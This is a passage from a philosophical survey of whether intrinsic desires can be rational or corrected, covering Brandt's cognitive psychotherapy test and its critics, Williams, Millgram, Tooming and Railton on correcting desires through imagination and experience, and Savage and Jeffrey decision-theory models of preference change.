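If the desire does fade, the weighing model can't explain why, because no opposing desire has outweighed it. Piper makes a similar point with a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who finds sixty too far off to worry about. If the facts extinguish his desire to start smoking, they protect his future self without relying on any present concern for it. This is hard to reconcile with Brandt's official view that belief alone never motivates anyone. Piper argues that when the procedure creates a new desire, Brandt is following the model of Thomas Nagel, the rationalist he meant to oppose.

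Whether he is really following Nagel depends on how the procedure works. Sinhababu's principle about changing desires covers only reasoning, so a Humean has nothing to explain if the lawyer's ambition fades only because an old association has worn off. Brandt's procedure therefore helps the rationalist only if it is a kind of reasoning.

### Desires that will not move

Some desires would survive any number of sessions because they are too deeply ingrained to change. Brandt accepts that desires learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish them "qualify as rational" by his definition.

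Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may have lost his job, his family and his friends, and know why. If he still wants to drink after repeatedly facing these facts, his desire to drink is rational by Brandt's definition. We could insist that he has not fully taken in the facts, but if our only evidence is that he still wants to drink, we are assuming what the test was supposed to establish.

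Part of the trouble is that Brandt defines irrational desires and then calls all others rational. Sennett suggests three categories instead. Desires that the procedure would change are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not affect are neither. The alcoholic's desire would then be non-rational, like the hunger of the patient waiting for an operation. This describes the desire better but still gives us no way to criticise it.

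Piper traces the problem to Brandt's account of which information is relevant. Brandt needs such an account because nobody could consider every fact. He counts information as relevant to a desire if it would affect that desire. He cannot define relevant facts as those that count for or against the desire, because that would bring values back in. Piper objects that his definition is circular. If someone desires "alcoholic oblivion" and what she has read in a medical journal about alcohol and the liver does not affect that desire, we cannot accuse her of ignoring relevant facts, because any fact that leaves her desire unchanged is irrelevant by definition.

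Brandt has a partial answer. Piper's drinker has read an article only once, and the facts about the liver are still relevant to her if vivid, repeated exposure would make them affect her. In that case, Brandt can say that she is ignoring something relevant today. But this answer does not help with a drinker who would remain unmoved after the full procedure. Liver disease seems to be a consideration against drinking for him too, and Brandt has to say that it has no bearing on whether his desire is rational.

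### Understanding or conditioning?

The opposite problem arises when a desire does change. Piper argues that Brandt confuses association with understanding. She describes an adult who, as a baby, associated condensed milk with being looked after, and whose craving for it is now so overwhelming that they neglect friendship and other sources of comfort. Another adult is averse to relaxation and jokes because, as a child, they associated play with punishment. Brandt would call both desires irrational, and breaking the associations would probably do both people good. But Piper thinks this shows only that Brandt can distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

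The case of the playless adult is less clear than she suggests. If they avoid play because they half-believe that someone will punish them for it, pointing out that nobody will is a good criticism. The same is true of the woman who fears the spaniel, if she expects it to bite. In these cases discrimination corrects something like a bad inference. But the person who craves condensed milk may simply love the taste. Reminding them that the milk is different from a mother would then correct no mistake, even if it eventually spoiled the taste.

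The need for repetition also makes the process look like conditioning. Someone who understands why a proof works does not need to hear it forty times before believing the conclusion. Sennett asks whether the vividness, repetition and timing in Brandt's definition are cognitive at all, and why Brandt allows them while forbidding relaxation. Brandt could reply that we forget and get distracted, so we may need reminders before a fact we already know has its proper influence. That is fair for the first few repetitions, but if the fortieth still makes a difference to someone who had the fact clearly in mind at the thirty-ninth, it is harder to believe that they are still learning from it.

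Brandt notices that very few desires would survive if breaking an association were enough to discredit them. By reminding ourselves often enough of the difference between a thing and whatever first made it pleasant, we could conceivably weaken almost any liking we have learned. His examples include "a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother" and even the desire for one's own happiness. To avoid calling all of these irrational, he says that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition actually would, and not just conceivably could, diminish it.

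Piper replies that there is no distinction here, because what would "actually" happen under conditions that don't exist is still only something we conceive of. This seems wrong, because we can conceive of both a teaspoon and a sugar lump dissolving in tea, but only the sugar lump would. Her stronger objection is that we have to observe people to find out which desires would actually diminish, while Brandt wants to say in advance that benevolence would pass his test. He could do so only with a theory of learning good enough to predict the result.

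Brandt's distinction counts most people's affection for their mother as rational, but only because that affection is hard to shift. Suppose two sisters love their mother equally and know the same things about her. If both kept reminding themselves that she is not the warmth and food they first associated with her, the first sister would gradually lose her affection and the second would not. Brandt's test therefore counts only the first sister's love as irrational, though it is hard to see what she has got wrong.

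In Hubin's example, a man loses his taste for tripe. His appetite fails Brandt's test, but it is hard to see what was wrong with it. A more ordinary case is the desire to have children, which, Hubin remarks, might not survive enough vivid thoughts of dirty nappies and sleepless nights. He admits there is "something that could be said on the other side". But a couple could consider both sides carefully and still find that the thought of nappies had put them off more than they believed it should.

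Hubin concludes that Brandt asks whether a desire *would* survive the facts, when what matters is whether it *should*. He imagines that vividly considering all the facts about some desire puts the brain in an electrochemical state that destroys the capacity to want anything. The desire would then fail the test, but its failure would have no bearing on whether it was rational. The example is far-fetched, but so is the idea of someone vividly considering all the facts.

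Hubin makes a similar argument about desires the procedure would create. Suppose a woman wants some result and knows that a certain act would bring it about with no drawbacks for her. Because of a quirk of her nervous system, no amount of vivid reflection would make her want to do the act. She still has a reason to do it, which comes from her existing desire for the result. Hubin defends a Humean view, but a rationalist can agree with him that the test gives the wrong answer.

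Drugs, rewards and psychoanalysis can also change desires, and Sennett asks why a desire's response to facts should tell us more about it than its response to any of these. A behaviourist could conclude that desires are conditioned responses, and a pharmacologist could conclude that they are states of the neurons. We can say that evidence changes beliefs through the normal process of forming them, while a drug disrupts that process. Sennett finds no comparable argument that vivid repetition works through the normal process of forming desires.

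Retracting the fact would help only a little to show why a desire disappeared. If repetition had merely worn out the lawyer's ambition, it might stay gone even after she learned that some of what she had pictured was false. But the appetite for tripe could return after a correction too, so a desire's return doesn't show that it was lost for a good reason.

### Why trust the result?

Even if we could predict exactly what would happen to a person's desires under Brandt's conditions, Allan Gibbard's work suggests a reason why this would not settle which of them are rational. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), he distinguishes the psychological question of what we would judge in certain conditions from the normative question of whether to trust those judgements. He does not discuss Brandt in this passage, but the conditions he considers are close to Brandt's. They include full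 information "vividly taken in and contemplated" and an alert, dispassionate frame of mind.

Gibbard's example is a father on a riverbank who can save either his own daughter or two children he does not know. Suppose we find that, in ideal conditions, we would judge that he ought to save his daughter. We can then conclude that he ought to, but only because in calling the conditions ideal we have already accepted that judgements made in them should be trusted. For Gibbard, accepting this is a kind of plan to rely on whatever we would think in those conditions, and psychological findings cannot settle whether to adopt that plan.

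The point about judgements also applies to desires. The lawyer could accept that her ambition would fade after months of vivid reflection, and still ask whether she should defer to the person she would become. She might think that person had lost her nerve. To answer her, we would have to say what is good about forming desires through such reflection.

It is unclear which conditions Brandt has in mind, because a fact can be vivid in more than one way. The lawyer can picture the evening when the firm announces her promotion, or an ordinary Tuesday three years later when she is having lunch with a client who bores her. Both pictures are accurate and detailed, but the first would probably strengthen her desire and the second weaken it. Brandt could tell her to consider both, but she would still need to know how long to spend on each. He concedes that we cannot hold everything in mind adequately,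 or equally, at the same time, and says we should come as close as we can. Piper objects that he gives no standard of adequate representation for judging how close we have come.

According to Hubin, Brandt gives two reasons to care about the result of the test. People prefer to have rational desires, because they feel a kind of dissonance when their desires are irrational, and irrational desires tend to make people less happy. But Brandt admits that these reasons have no force for someone who does not care about happiness or avoiding dissonance. Hubin observes that a Humean can accept all of this, since the reason to have rational desires then comes from the person's other desires.

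### A replacement for "good"

Brandt would answer many of these objections by saying that he is offering what he calls reforming definitions of "rational" and "good", which are proposals to use the words in a new and clearer way, rather than describing what people already mean by them. He proposes replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire, and some theories of well-being adopt a similar idea. His definition of "good" has drawn a good deal of discussion, including J. David Velleman's article *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988).

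Sennett quotes two claims Brandt makes for replacing "good" with "rationally desired". The first is that, in the uses that matter to philosophy, we can make no "identifiable point" with "good" that we could not make with "rationally desired". The second is that "rationally desired" lets us say some useful things that "good" does not. For example, we know roughly what would count as an answer if we ask how much of the lawyer's ambition would survive if she knew what partners do all day, but we may not even agree on how to start answering whether partnership is good.

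This makes the counterexamples less decisive. It sounds wrong to call the alcoholic's desire rational, but a new definition can depart from ordinary usage, as when biologists decided that whales are not fish. However, it must still serve the purpose of the old one. People call desires irrational mainly to criticise them, and Brandt's definition would let us criticise the man who has gone off tripe but not the alcoholic.

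Sennett also suspects that the first claim is empty. If a point is "identifiable" only when we can restate it in value-free language, then by definition value-free language can make every identifiable point that "good" makes. If Brandt means something stronger, he has to answer R. M. Hare, who held that part of the meaning of moral words is prescriptive and that no description can replace it. Brandt's answer, as Piper reports it, is that we both describe and recommend an action when we call it rational. That may be true of the word as people now use it, but if we redefine "rational" to mean "would survive the procedure", it is unclear why calling an action rational should still recommend it.

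The proposal does have attractions, though. A Humean and a rationalist who disagree about whether status is worth wanting could still agree on whether a given desire for status would survive exposure to the facts. And because a claim that a desire would survive is about what would happen to a person, evidence can count against it. Piper points out that the procedure is not quite free of values, since it favours analysis and self-scrutiny over spontaneity and intuition. But she doesn't hold this against Brandt, because rational discussion requires valuing analysis and self-scrutiny to some degree.

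Brandt's evidence in 1979 was weaker than he needed. Many of the therapies that confronted patients with facts also relaxed them or put them under a form of hypnosis, on the theory that a relaxed patient is more receptive. Brandt's procedure forbids relaxation, and Sennett points out that the success of such a therapy does not show that the facts would have worked without it. Brandt expected some scepticism about his psychology, but said that even if his generalisations needed correcting, he would have shown how to draw conclusions about value from whatever theory replaced them.

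### Repairing the test

In *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, Kelley proposes a similar test that avoids some of these problems. Simplifying slightly, a thing is good relative to a person if they would be positively motivated towards it after considering enough facts about it that no further facts would change that motivation. The facts can be of any kind, whether or not anyone could discover them, so the smoker of 1900 no longer gets a favourable verdict merely because of when they lived. Any inference that affects the person's motivation must be valid or otherwise sound. The process is also incomplete if paying attention to some fact for longer would change the result.

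The rule about inferences counts against the fear of dogs if that fear rests on concluding from one bite that all dogs bite. It also bears on the case of the adult who expects punishment for playing. The demand for stability helps exclude passing reactions. If the man who went off tripe would get his appetite back after learning how thoroughly cooks clean it, or just thinking about it until he was bored, his disgust was only a stage in the process and does not count.

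But his disgust might last. He has not inferred anything from the origin of the tripe, so no rule about inference applies, and if no further fact would change his disgust, it is stable. When someone learns the facts could matter too. Someone who heard about the slaughterhouse before tasting tripe might always be disgusted by it, while someone who learned the same things after years of happy Sunday dinners might never stop enjoying it. Kelley's definition does not specify which of these is the proper end of the process.

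Piper suggests a more radical change. She compares Brandt's test with John Stuart Mill's view that the higher pleasures are those preferred by most people who know both kinds. On a "democratic" reading of Mill, the majority's preference makes a pleasure higher, while on an "elite" reading, the majority prefers it because their experience lets them see that it is already higher. Brandt's test is democratic because it counts a desire as rational if it survives for any reason. On an elite version, a rational desire would survive because the person recognised that it was rational.

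An elite test would give the right results in most of the cases that are problems for Brandt. The alcoholic's desire would fail, because it survives out of habit and not because he sees merit in it. The first sister's affection could pass even though repetition would wear it away, provided that we ignore cases where something stops her from recognising its merits. But as Piper says, Brandt would then have to explain what makes a desire rational before it is tested, and how people can recognise this.

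If the lawyer's desire for status survives, he would also have to answer the question he hoped to avoid, which is whether she sees something worth wanting in status or is just used to wanting it, and she may not be able to tell us.

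## Correcting desires through imagination and experience

The lawyer could find out more by becoming a partner. If the job bored her, she might say that she had been wrong to want it, even if she could not name any fact about it that she hadn't already known. People often talk this way about jobs, marriages and houses. Several philosophers take such talk seriously and think that we correct our desires largely by imagining the objects of those desires more fully or by experiencing them. Their position lies between the Humean's and the rationalist's. They start from what a person already cares about or enjoys, but they think that reflection and experience can do more than show her how to get it.

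### What imagination can change

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams uses the petrol case to introduce his theory that what a person has reason to do depends on their "subjective motivational set", or *S*. This set contains their desires in the ordinary sense, as well as their loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. None of these has to be selfish. Williams later said that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from their *S*.

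Such a route can involve something other than finding a means to an end. Someone might work out the most pleasant way of doing something, or fit two aims together by pursuing one before the other. If they can't achieve both, they might ask which matters more to them. Williams denies that this comparison requires both aims to supply different amounts of the same thing.

Deliberation can also change what is in *S*. A person may want something only because they have not imagined well enough what it would be like. Suppose Martin has wanted for years to live alone on a small island. He knows the ferry timetable and the hours of daylight. One evening he imagines an ordinary February day there, when it is dark by four and he has seen an otter but has nobody to tell. He stops wanting to go. He has learned no new facts about the island, but he now has what Williams calls a "more concrete sense of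 what would be involved". Imagination can also create desires. Picturing life on the island might have made Martin want to restore an old boat.

If Martin wanted the island life for its own sake, Williams allows deliberation to remove a desire in a way that Sinhababu's rule forbids, because Martin's desire was not a combination of another desire with a belief about means, which deliberation could break up. But Williams keeps Hume's claim that deliberation needs a motivation to start from, and he uses it to argue against "external" reasons, which would apply to people whatever their motivations. If Owen Wingrave had an external reason to join the army, he would have to be able to acquire the motive to join by deliberating correctly. But nothing in his *S* leads to that motive, and if something did, the reason would be internal.

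Williams accepts that a man has no reason to take the medicine he needs if he does not care about his health and would not come to care however well he deliberated. We would rarely know that someone was like this, and we usually suspect that at some level they want to be well. If we did know, we could still call the man imprudent, but Williams thinks it would be "bluff" to call him irrational.

It is not obvious that Williams can give imagination this much power and still be so confident about Owen. Perhaps a good enough novel about soldiers would make Owen want to enlist. Williams would presumably reply that the novel must work on something already in Owen's *S*, such as his admiration for courage. But he also thinks there is no fixed point at which rational thought becomes inspiration, or inspiration becomes conversion. If a conversion can count as deliberation, we cannot say with much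 confidence what a person's *S* rules out. Williams welcomes this vagueness as a true feature of practical reasoning. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* gives him a qualified defence, and traces the vagueness partly to his view that imagination, rather than a set of rules, guides deliberation.

The vagueness is easier to accept when we ask whether someone has a reason than when we ask whether a change of desire was a correction. Suppose Martin's sister wants him to stay nearby, so she gets him to picture having appendicitis in a gale, again and again, until the thought of the island makes him feel sick. He knows that this is very unlikely to happen, so Williams can't object that he has a false belief. Yet picturing it seems to have misled him, whereas picturing the Tuesday in February seems to have helped him.

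We might say that Martin's fear is out of proportion. If this means out of proportion to the other things he cares about, the standard still comes from his *S*, but someone whose other cares were just as distorted would pass. If it means out of proportion to how much the risk really matters, the standard does not come from his desires at all, and "sound" contains the kind of reason that Williams wanted to do without. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* describes a similar strategy for critics. Without claiming that external reasons exist, they could try to show that the doctrine fails on its own terms because it relies on the notion of a rationally sound route.

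### Making a vague end specific

In another of Williams's examples, a person who wants entertainment has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. They are looking for something that would count as an entertaining evening, not something that would cause one. Williams refers here to Aurel Kolnai. The title of Kolnai's essay *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about what promotes our ends and not about the ends themselves.

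David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's view was less restrictive than that remark suggests. Something can be "toward" an end by causing it, as putting on a cloak makes a cold person warm, or by being part of what achieving the end consists in. Wiggins thinks that Aristotle treats working out what the end is as an intellectual problem, so a person can get it wrong. A self-indulgent man's choices, for example, show that he is mistaken about what is worth pursuing.

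Suppose Ruth wants to do something in memory of her father. She thinks of a bench in the park with his name on it, then remembers that he hated fuss and hardly ever sat down. He spent his Saturdays on an allotment, which the council is about to give to someone else. She decides to take it over. Growing beans there is itself a way of honouring him, rather than a cause of his being honoured in the way that the cloak is a cause of warmth.

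A Humean can say that Ruth's desire to keep the allotment is derived, since she sees keeping it as a case of something else she wants. But her situation differs somewhat from that of the man who wanted gin. He already knew what would count as gin and only needed to learn which bottle held it. Ruth's original wish left open whether a bench would satisfy it. She had to make the wish more definite before she could fulfil it, and facts about her father helped her do this well.

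In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson asks how a person can avoid making such choices arbitrarily, given that their other ends, some of which conflict, also affect how best to specify the one in question. Ruth, for example, has small children and a bad back. She could weigh these against her father's memory, but they also affect what would honour him, because they could leave her with a plot full of weeds, which would have appalled him.

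So deliberating about ends can involve more than finding means or comparing the strengths of desires, but this does not show that deliberation can give someone a new ultimate end. Ruth cared about her father's memory from the start. A person who thought it pointless to do anything for the dead would not have started with a vague wish that deliberation could make specific.

### Learning what matters by trying it

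Elijah Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, thinks that experience can give us new ends. He starts from the worry that we justify desires by other desires until we reach some that nothing justifies, which makes all of them look arbitrary. Chains of belief also end somewhere, but this bothers few people except sceptics, because many of these chains end in observation. When I open the refrigerator and see milk, I believe there is milk without inferring it from anything else, though I could still be wrong. Millgram argues that pleasure plays roughly the same role for desires as observation does for beliefs.

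One of his examples is Michelle, who looked after office plants for a living. When a tree lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to save it because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. To her surprise, this was "a big thrill". She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and decided that her next job would involve more of it.

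Unhappiness can be informative too. Pat was working as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each new job with enthusiasm, soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and got fired. She cried all the time and took a long while to work out why. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order. Pat says she learned from her despair that she was doing the wrong thing. She didn't first decide to avoid despair and then work out that waitressing was causing it.

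Millgram later called this kind of reasoning practical induction. People generalise from pleasant and unpleasant experiences about what is worth pursuing, much as they generalise from observations about the world. In *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he says that people consult their experience when they want to know the facts but discount it when deciding what to do, as though they should already know what they want.

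Millgram treats Michelle's pleasure as a sign that trees are desirable, not as her goal. This is his reply to the obvious objection that she wanted pleasure all along and only discovered that trees provide it. He compares pleasure to conviction. People who investigate a question usually end up with more convictions than they started with, but they were looking for the truth, not the feeling of being convinced. Someone who wanted only the feeling could seek out well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases, if she knew that she always found them convincing. But once she knew why she believed them, she would probably stop believing them. Similarly, a pleasure tends to feel hollow when we think it doesn't indicate anything desirable.

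Sinhababu's theory suggests a different objection, that pleasure is a sign of a desire one already has. Michelle wanted the tree to survive for the sake of the budget and thought it had little chance, so she should have felt a burst of pleasure when it recovered. But that desire can't explain why she then looked for a new career. A free replacement from the nursery would have saved just as much money, and it would hardly have had that effect. The Humean must add that she had an unnoticed desire to nurse living things back to health. Perhaps she did, and she learned this about herself when the tree recovered. But as with Roberta, we would want some evidence that she had this desire before then.

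Millgram has more trouble saying what pleasure is evidence of. He calls it a judgement, possibly mistaken, that what one is experiencing is desirable. Critics will point out that people enjoy different things and that pleasures fade. He answers that different things are desirable for different people, and that a twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first. Similarly, if a bank charges three dollars for each balance check, the balance will be different every time, but each reading can still be correct.

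These answers are sensible, but Millgram thinks pleasure can mislead us, as it does the drug addict, so on his view desirability does not always vary with pleasure. To recognise such cases, we need another way to tell what is desirable. He allows that we have other ways, including inference and hunches, but he does not explain what makes a thing desirable. So he gives good reason to think people use pleasure as evidence about their ends, but a Humean and a rationalist could still disagree about what it is evidence for.

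### Satisfaction as the standard

Uku Tooming tries to say what a correct desire would be. *Desire's Own Reasons* holds that a reason properly belongs to desire only if it acts on the desire directly and the person can understand it as a reason. A bribe fails the first condition. If a billionaire offers me a million pounds to want a saucer of mud, I have an excellent reason to get myself to want it, perhaps by hypnosis, but thinking about the money will not make mud more attractive. A drug that directly produced a craving for mud would fail the second, because I would have no idea what was supposed to be appealing about it.

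Tooming then looks for the standard that such reasons appeal to. Tooming rejects the idea that a desire is correct when it is fulfilled, in the way that a belief is correct when it is true. For example, a thirsty person in a desert has an unfulfilled desire for water, but there is nothing wrong with that desire.

Tooming also rejects second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, as the standard. If a man wishes he wanted to go running, his wish is a good reason to find a running partner, but it doesn't make running attractive, just as the bribe doesn't make mud attractive. The remaining candidate is goodness, and many philosophers think that desires present their objects as good. But I can agree that bell-ringing is good without wanting to do it, and I don't seem to be making a mistake.

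Tooming proposes instead that a desire is correct if fulfilling it would satisfy the person who has it. The lawyer's desire is fulfilled on the day the firm makes her a partner, but she may not be satisfied then or later. The proposal would explain why bell-ringing can be worth wanting for one person and not for another. It also fits the two conditions fairly well. When Martin realises how lonely he would be on the island, the thought makes the island less attractive to him, and he understands why.

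Millgram treats the pleasure of getting something as evidence that it is desirable. Tooming proposes that the person's satisfaction is what makes the desire correct, so we no longer have to explain what else the satisfaction is evidence of. But if something thoroughly satisfies a person, we can then no longer object that it was not worth wanting, at least when we judge the desire by its own standard.

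### Desires that learn

Peter Railton describes how experience could bring desires closer to such a standard. His chapter in *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Lauria and Deonna, discusses a lawyer who gets her dream job at a leading New York firm, becomes a partner ahead of schedule, and says she has learned that this isn't the life she wants after all.

On the orthodox view, only her beliefs have changed. She always wanted a satisfying life and wrongly thought partnership would give her one. Philosophers who take this view often add that a change in desire cannot literally be learning, because desires are not true or false. Railton answers that degrees of confidence are not true or false either. If I am 70 per cent confident that it will rain, neither rain nor sunshine makes that confidence true. Yet I can revise it well or badly as evidence comes in, and he thinks I can do the same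 with the strength of a desire.

Railton treats a desire as a state with several connected parts. A favourable feeling towards a represented outcome produces an expectation that the outcome will be satisfying or beneficial, and a corresponding motivation to bring it about. The feeling strengthens if experience is better than expected and weakens if it is worse. Railton thinks that a desire has both directions of fit, because the feeling can fit or fail to fit the value of its object, while the motivation is directed at changing the world.

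He gives no formula, but we can illustrate the idea with a simple rule. Suppose the lawyer's favourable feeling towards being a partner starts at 8, and her experience of the job is worth only 3. If each month closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the feeling falls to 7 after one month, 6.2 after two and about 5.6 after three. It keeps falling over these months even though she may have known exactly what the job was like by the end of the first week.

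This delay gives Railton his best answer to the orthodox view. If only her beliefs had learned from experience, her desire should have weakened as soon as they changed. Railton finds support in Hume, who observed that we can be fully convinced that a distant good is better than a near one and still prefer the near one. Hume also said that people desire objects according to their situation rather than their "intrinsic value", which suggests he did not think that only beliefs could be mistaken.

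Railton does not apply the account to every motive. Hunger, as people usually conceive of it, is a bodily drive that need not represent anything, so experience has nothing to correct. But he doubts that drives explain most eating. Dogs kept full through a feeding tube still strongly wanted to eat when they saw food, and he takes this to mean that they represented eating favourably.

*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post, raises an objection to an earlier paper of Railton's that also applies here. In Railton's example, someone wants to try an exotic fruit, expecting a new and pleasant taste. The post suggests that this desire is purely instrumental and that the person really wants the expected taste. Hume's longing for a fruit of "excellent relish" can be read the same way. If every expectation reveals a further desire like this, then Railton has described only how we revise derived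 desires, which the orthodox view already allows.

Millgram has a reply to this strategy, though he wasn't discussing Railton. Suppose I want a blender, think about it, and decide I would rather have a food processor. An instrumentalist may say that I really wanted an impressive kitchen gadget. If I then decide on expensive spices, the instrumentalist may say that I really wanted excitement in the kitchen. If this continues, the instrumentalist will eventually say that I really wanted to be happy. But I can't work out what to do from that desire until I have decided what my happiness would consist in. That decision is most of what we meant by deliberating about ends, and the instrumentalist has merely reclassified it as reasoning about facts.

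The reply is more convincing for the lawyer than for the fruit. A pleasant taste is a specific thing to want, and the fruit is clearly a means to it. But "a satisfying life" is closer to a description of whatever the lawyer would be glad to have. If she had no more specific aim than that, it is misleading to say that she wanted partnership only as a means.

### Disappointment and mistake

Even if experience changes intrinsic desires, it may merely replace them rather than correct them. Suppose a second lawyer loves being a partner for ten years and then tires of it. Her desire fades through much the same process as the first lawyer's, but she was not wrong to have wanted the job. A third lawyer's husband dies in her first month as a partner, and after that nothing gives her any pleasure. If she concludes that partnership was not worth wanting, her conclusion is unreliable, because her grief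 would have kept her from enjoying any job.

Railton can deal with these cases by asking why experience fell short. The third lawyer could check whether she still enjoys anything else, and the second could remember that the job was once as good as she had hoped. Railton's approach has an advantage over Brandt's procedure, in which people mostly go over facts they already have, because each month in the job gives a lawyer new evidence about what it is like. That makes it easier to see why repetition should matter.

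A desire is harder to assess when satisfying it changes the person. Suppose Martin goes to the island after all. He is miserable for a year, but he gradually becomes quieter and more self-sufficient, and by the third winter he would not live anywhere else. His desire was a mistake if we judge it by the satisfaction of the sociable man who had it, but not if we judge it by that of the hermit he became.

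If the hermit's contentment is enough, then any desire is correct as long as fulfilling it would change us sufficiently. We could make all our desires correct by arranging to take a pill that would leave us content with whatever we got. But we can't go by first reactions either, or nobody could be right to want to like olives. The natural solution is to count satisfaction only when it comes from appreciating what the thing is really like. I think this is right, but it raises the problem we had with "sound" deliberation, because we now need to know what distinguishes appreciating the thing from merely being affected by it. Railton relies on something similar when he says that acquiring a new desire can count as learning if the person responds to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to "genuine values". His theory of a person's good might specify these values, but the mechanism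 of expectation and disappointment does not.

The claim that a desire was mistaken is most convincing when someone had specific expectations, got what they wanted, and found that it was different, because they can then say exactly what they got wrong. But these are also the cases in which a Humean can most easily say that the mistake was in a belief, which is a problem for the middle position. If the lawyer expected interesting cases and got lunches with clients, she was wrong about what partners do. If she knew about the lunches and was still surprised by how little she enjoyed the job, she was at least wrong about her own future feelings. To find a mistake only in her desire, we would have to look at the months when she knew both what partners do and how little she would enjoy it, and still wanted the job as much as before.

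### Wanting what one will never experience

Many people want things they will never experience. Suppose Helen gives money to protect a species of snail on a Pacific island. She will never go there, and she wants the snails to survive for centuries after her death. She won't be alive to feel satisfied if her desire is fulfilled.

We could instead ask whether she is satisfied when she believes that the snails will survive. But she would be just as satisfied if the charity's newsletter were false, and it would be strange if her desire could be correct just because a newsletter convinced her. The same problem affects desires about living people we have lost touch with. A mother who wants her son to be safe abroad does not merely want to feel reassured about him.

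Railton says that learning can also change people's more abstract or impersonal desires, provided they can detect, even indirectly, a difference between what they imagined and what bringing it about is really like. Helen might visit a rescue centre near her home, find a row of dismal tanks, and lose her enthusiasm for captive breeding. This would correct her idea of how to save snails, but she would still not have learned from experience whether it matters that a species survives when she is not there to see it.

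Millgram is in a better position because he does not make pleasure the standard. He says he may support a policy for the best of reasons while expecting to see only its unfortunate side effects, just as we believe the earth goes round the sun without expecting it to look that way. So Helen can think the snails' survival is desirable without expecting any pleasure from it. But her belief about the sun ultimately rests on observations somebody made. If pleasure plays the role for desires that observation plays for beliefs, we would have to explain how anyone's pleasure supports a conclusion about snails that nobody is enjoying.

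Distant outcomes are easier to imagine than to experience. Suppose a novelist wants her house to become a museum after she dies. She pictures schoolchildren walking past her slippers while a guide explains her divorce, and she no longer wants the museum. She will never experience it, but she seems to have seen something about it that counts against wanting it. Williams can describe this naturally, but he cannot say what makes it a discovery without explaining what "sound" means.

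The digger on the hillside is a more serious problem for the satisfaction standard. He need never meet the soldiers' families. If digging would go on satisfying him, his desire to dig is correct, and the families' distress affects its correctness only if thinking about them would make digging less satisfying. So the same desire would be correct in a callous man and mistaken in a kinder one. Tooming could reply that the distress is a reason not to dig but need not be a reason not to want to. But the digger himself took it to be a reason against both digging and wanting to dig.

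Anna's grudge raises a similar difficulty. If she had never learned that her rival was innocent, his humiliation might have satisfied her completely. We could deal with her case by requiring that the person would still be satisfied by getting what they want if they knew the relevant facts, since Anna would take no pleasure in his humiliation once she knew there had been no insult. This would not help with the callous digger, who could know all about the families and still enjoy his Sundays.

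## Formal models of preference change

The callous digger knows everything the kinder man knows about the soldiers' families and still wants to dig. If he started to care about them next month, his beliefs might stay exactly the same. A formal model of his change therefore has to let something other than his beliefs vary. To show that the change was rational, the model would also have to represent how the families' distress bears on whether digging is worth wanting.

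Decision theorists usually work with preferences, which compare two options, rather than with desires. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it does not rest on the person's other preferences together with their beliefs. Fundamental preferences are close to intrinsic desires, so we can call them intrinsic preferences. As an example of merely causal change, Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who learns by letter that a loved one has died and loses all interest in social events.

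### Savage and Jeffrey

Leonard Savage's 1954 framework divides a decision into acts, states of the world and consequences. A person chooses the act but not the state, and the two together determine the consequence. Suppose Clara has a well-paid job offer from a lender and doesn't know whether its customers can afford their loans. Accepting the job is an act, and the two possible states are that the customers can afford their loans and that they can't. If she accepts, the consequence is high pay with nobody hurt in the first state, and high pay at the expense of ruined customers in the second.

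As in the concert example, news changes only the probabilities. If Clara learns that most customers go bankrupt, she may turn the job down, but her utility for each consequence stays the same.

Savage defines a consequence so that its utility is the same whichever act and state produce it. If Clara found high pay less attractive after learning that it came from ruining customers, "high pay" would be an incomplete description, and we would have to split it into high pay with ruined customers and high pay without them. Once the descriptions include everything she cares about, learning a fact can only change which consequence she expects. But this is no evidence that learning facts leaves intrinsic preferences unchanged, because the framework assumes that Clara already has a utility for living off ruined customers, even if she has never considered the possibility.

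The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used a similar strategy in 1977 to argue that basic tastes never change. On this view, someone who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s but wouldn't wear them now has wanted social distinction all along, and only the clothes that confer it have changed. Stigler and Becker likewise argued that a heroin addict has a constant taste for "euphoria", but that using heroin now means more is needed to produce the same euphoria later.

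Strohmaier and Messerli think this strategy sometimes works, and that fashion may be a good example. They find it less plausible for heroin, which interferes with the brain and so probably affects whatever in it makes up our preferences. Keeping tastes fixed can also require assumptions as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, much as Humeans may have to posit an earlier desire in everyone who resembles Roberta. But even if heroin changes intrinsic preferences, the change is merely causal because heroin is a drug, so the rationalist needs a different kind of example.

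Richard Jeffrey's framework has no separate category of consequences. It assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, so Clara can want the lender's customers to be able to pay even if none of her choices depends on it. In Savage's framework she has no preferences between states. For Jeffrey, the desirability *V* of a proposition *A* is an average over the ways *A* might be true:

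*V*(*A*) = *P*(*S*₁ | *A*) *V*(*A* and *S*₁) + *P*(*S*₂ | *A*) *V*(*A* and *S*₂) + …

Here *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and *P*(*S*₁ | *A*) is the probability of *S*₁ given *A*.

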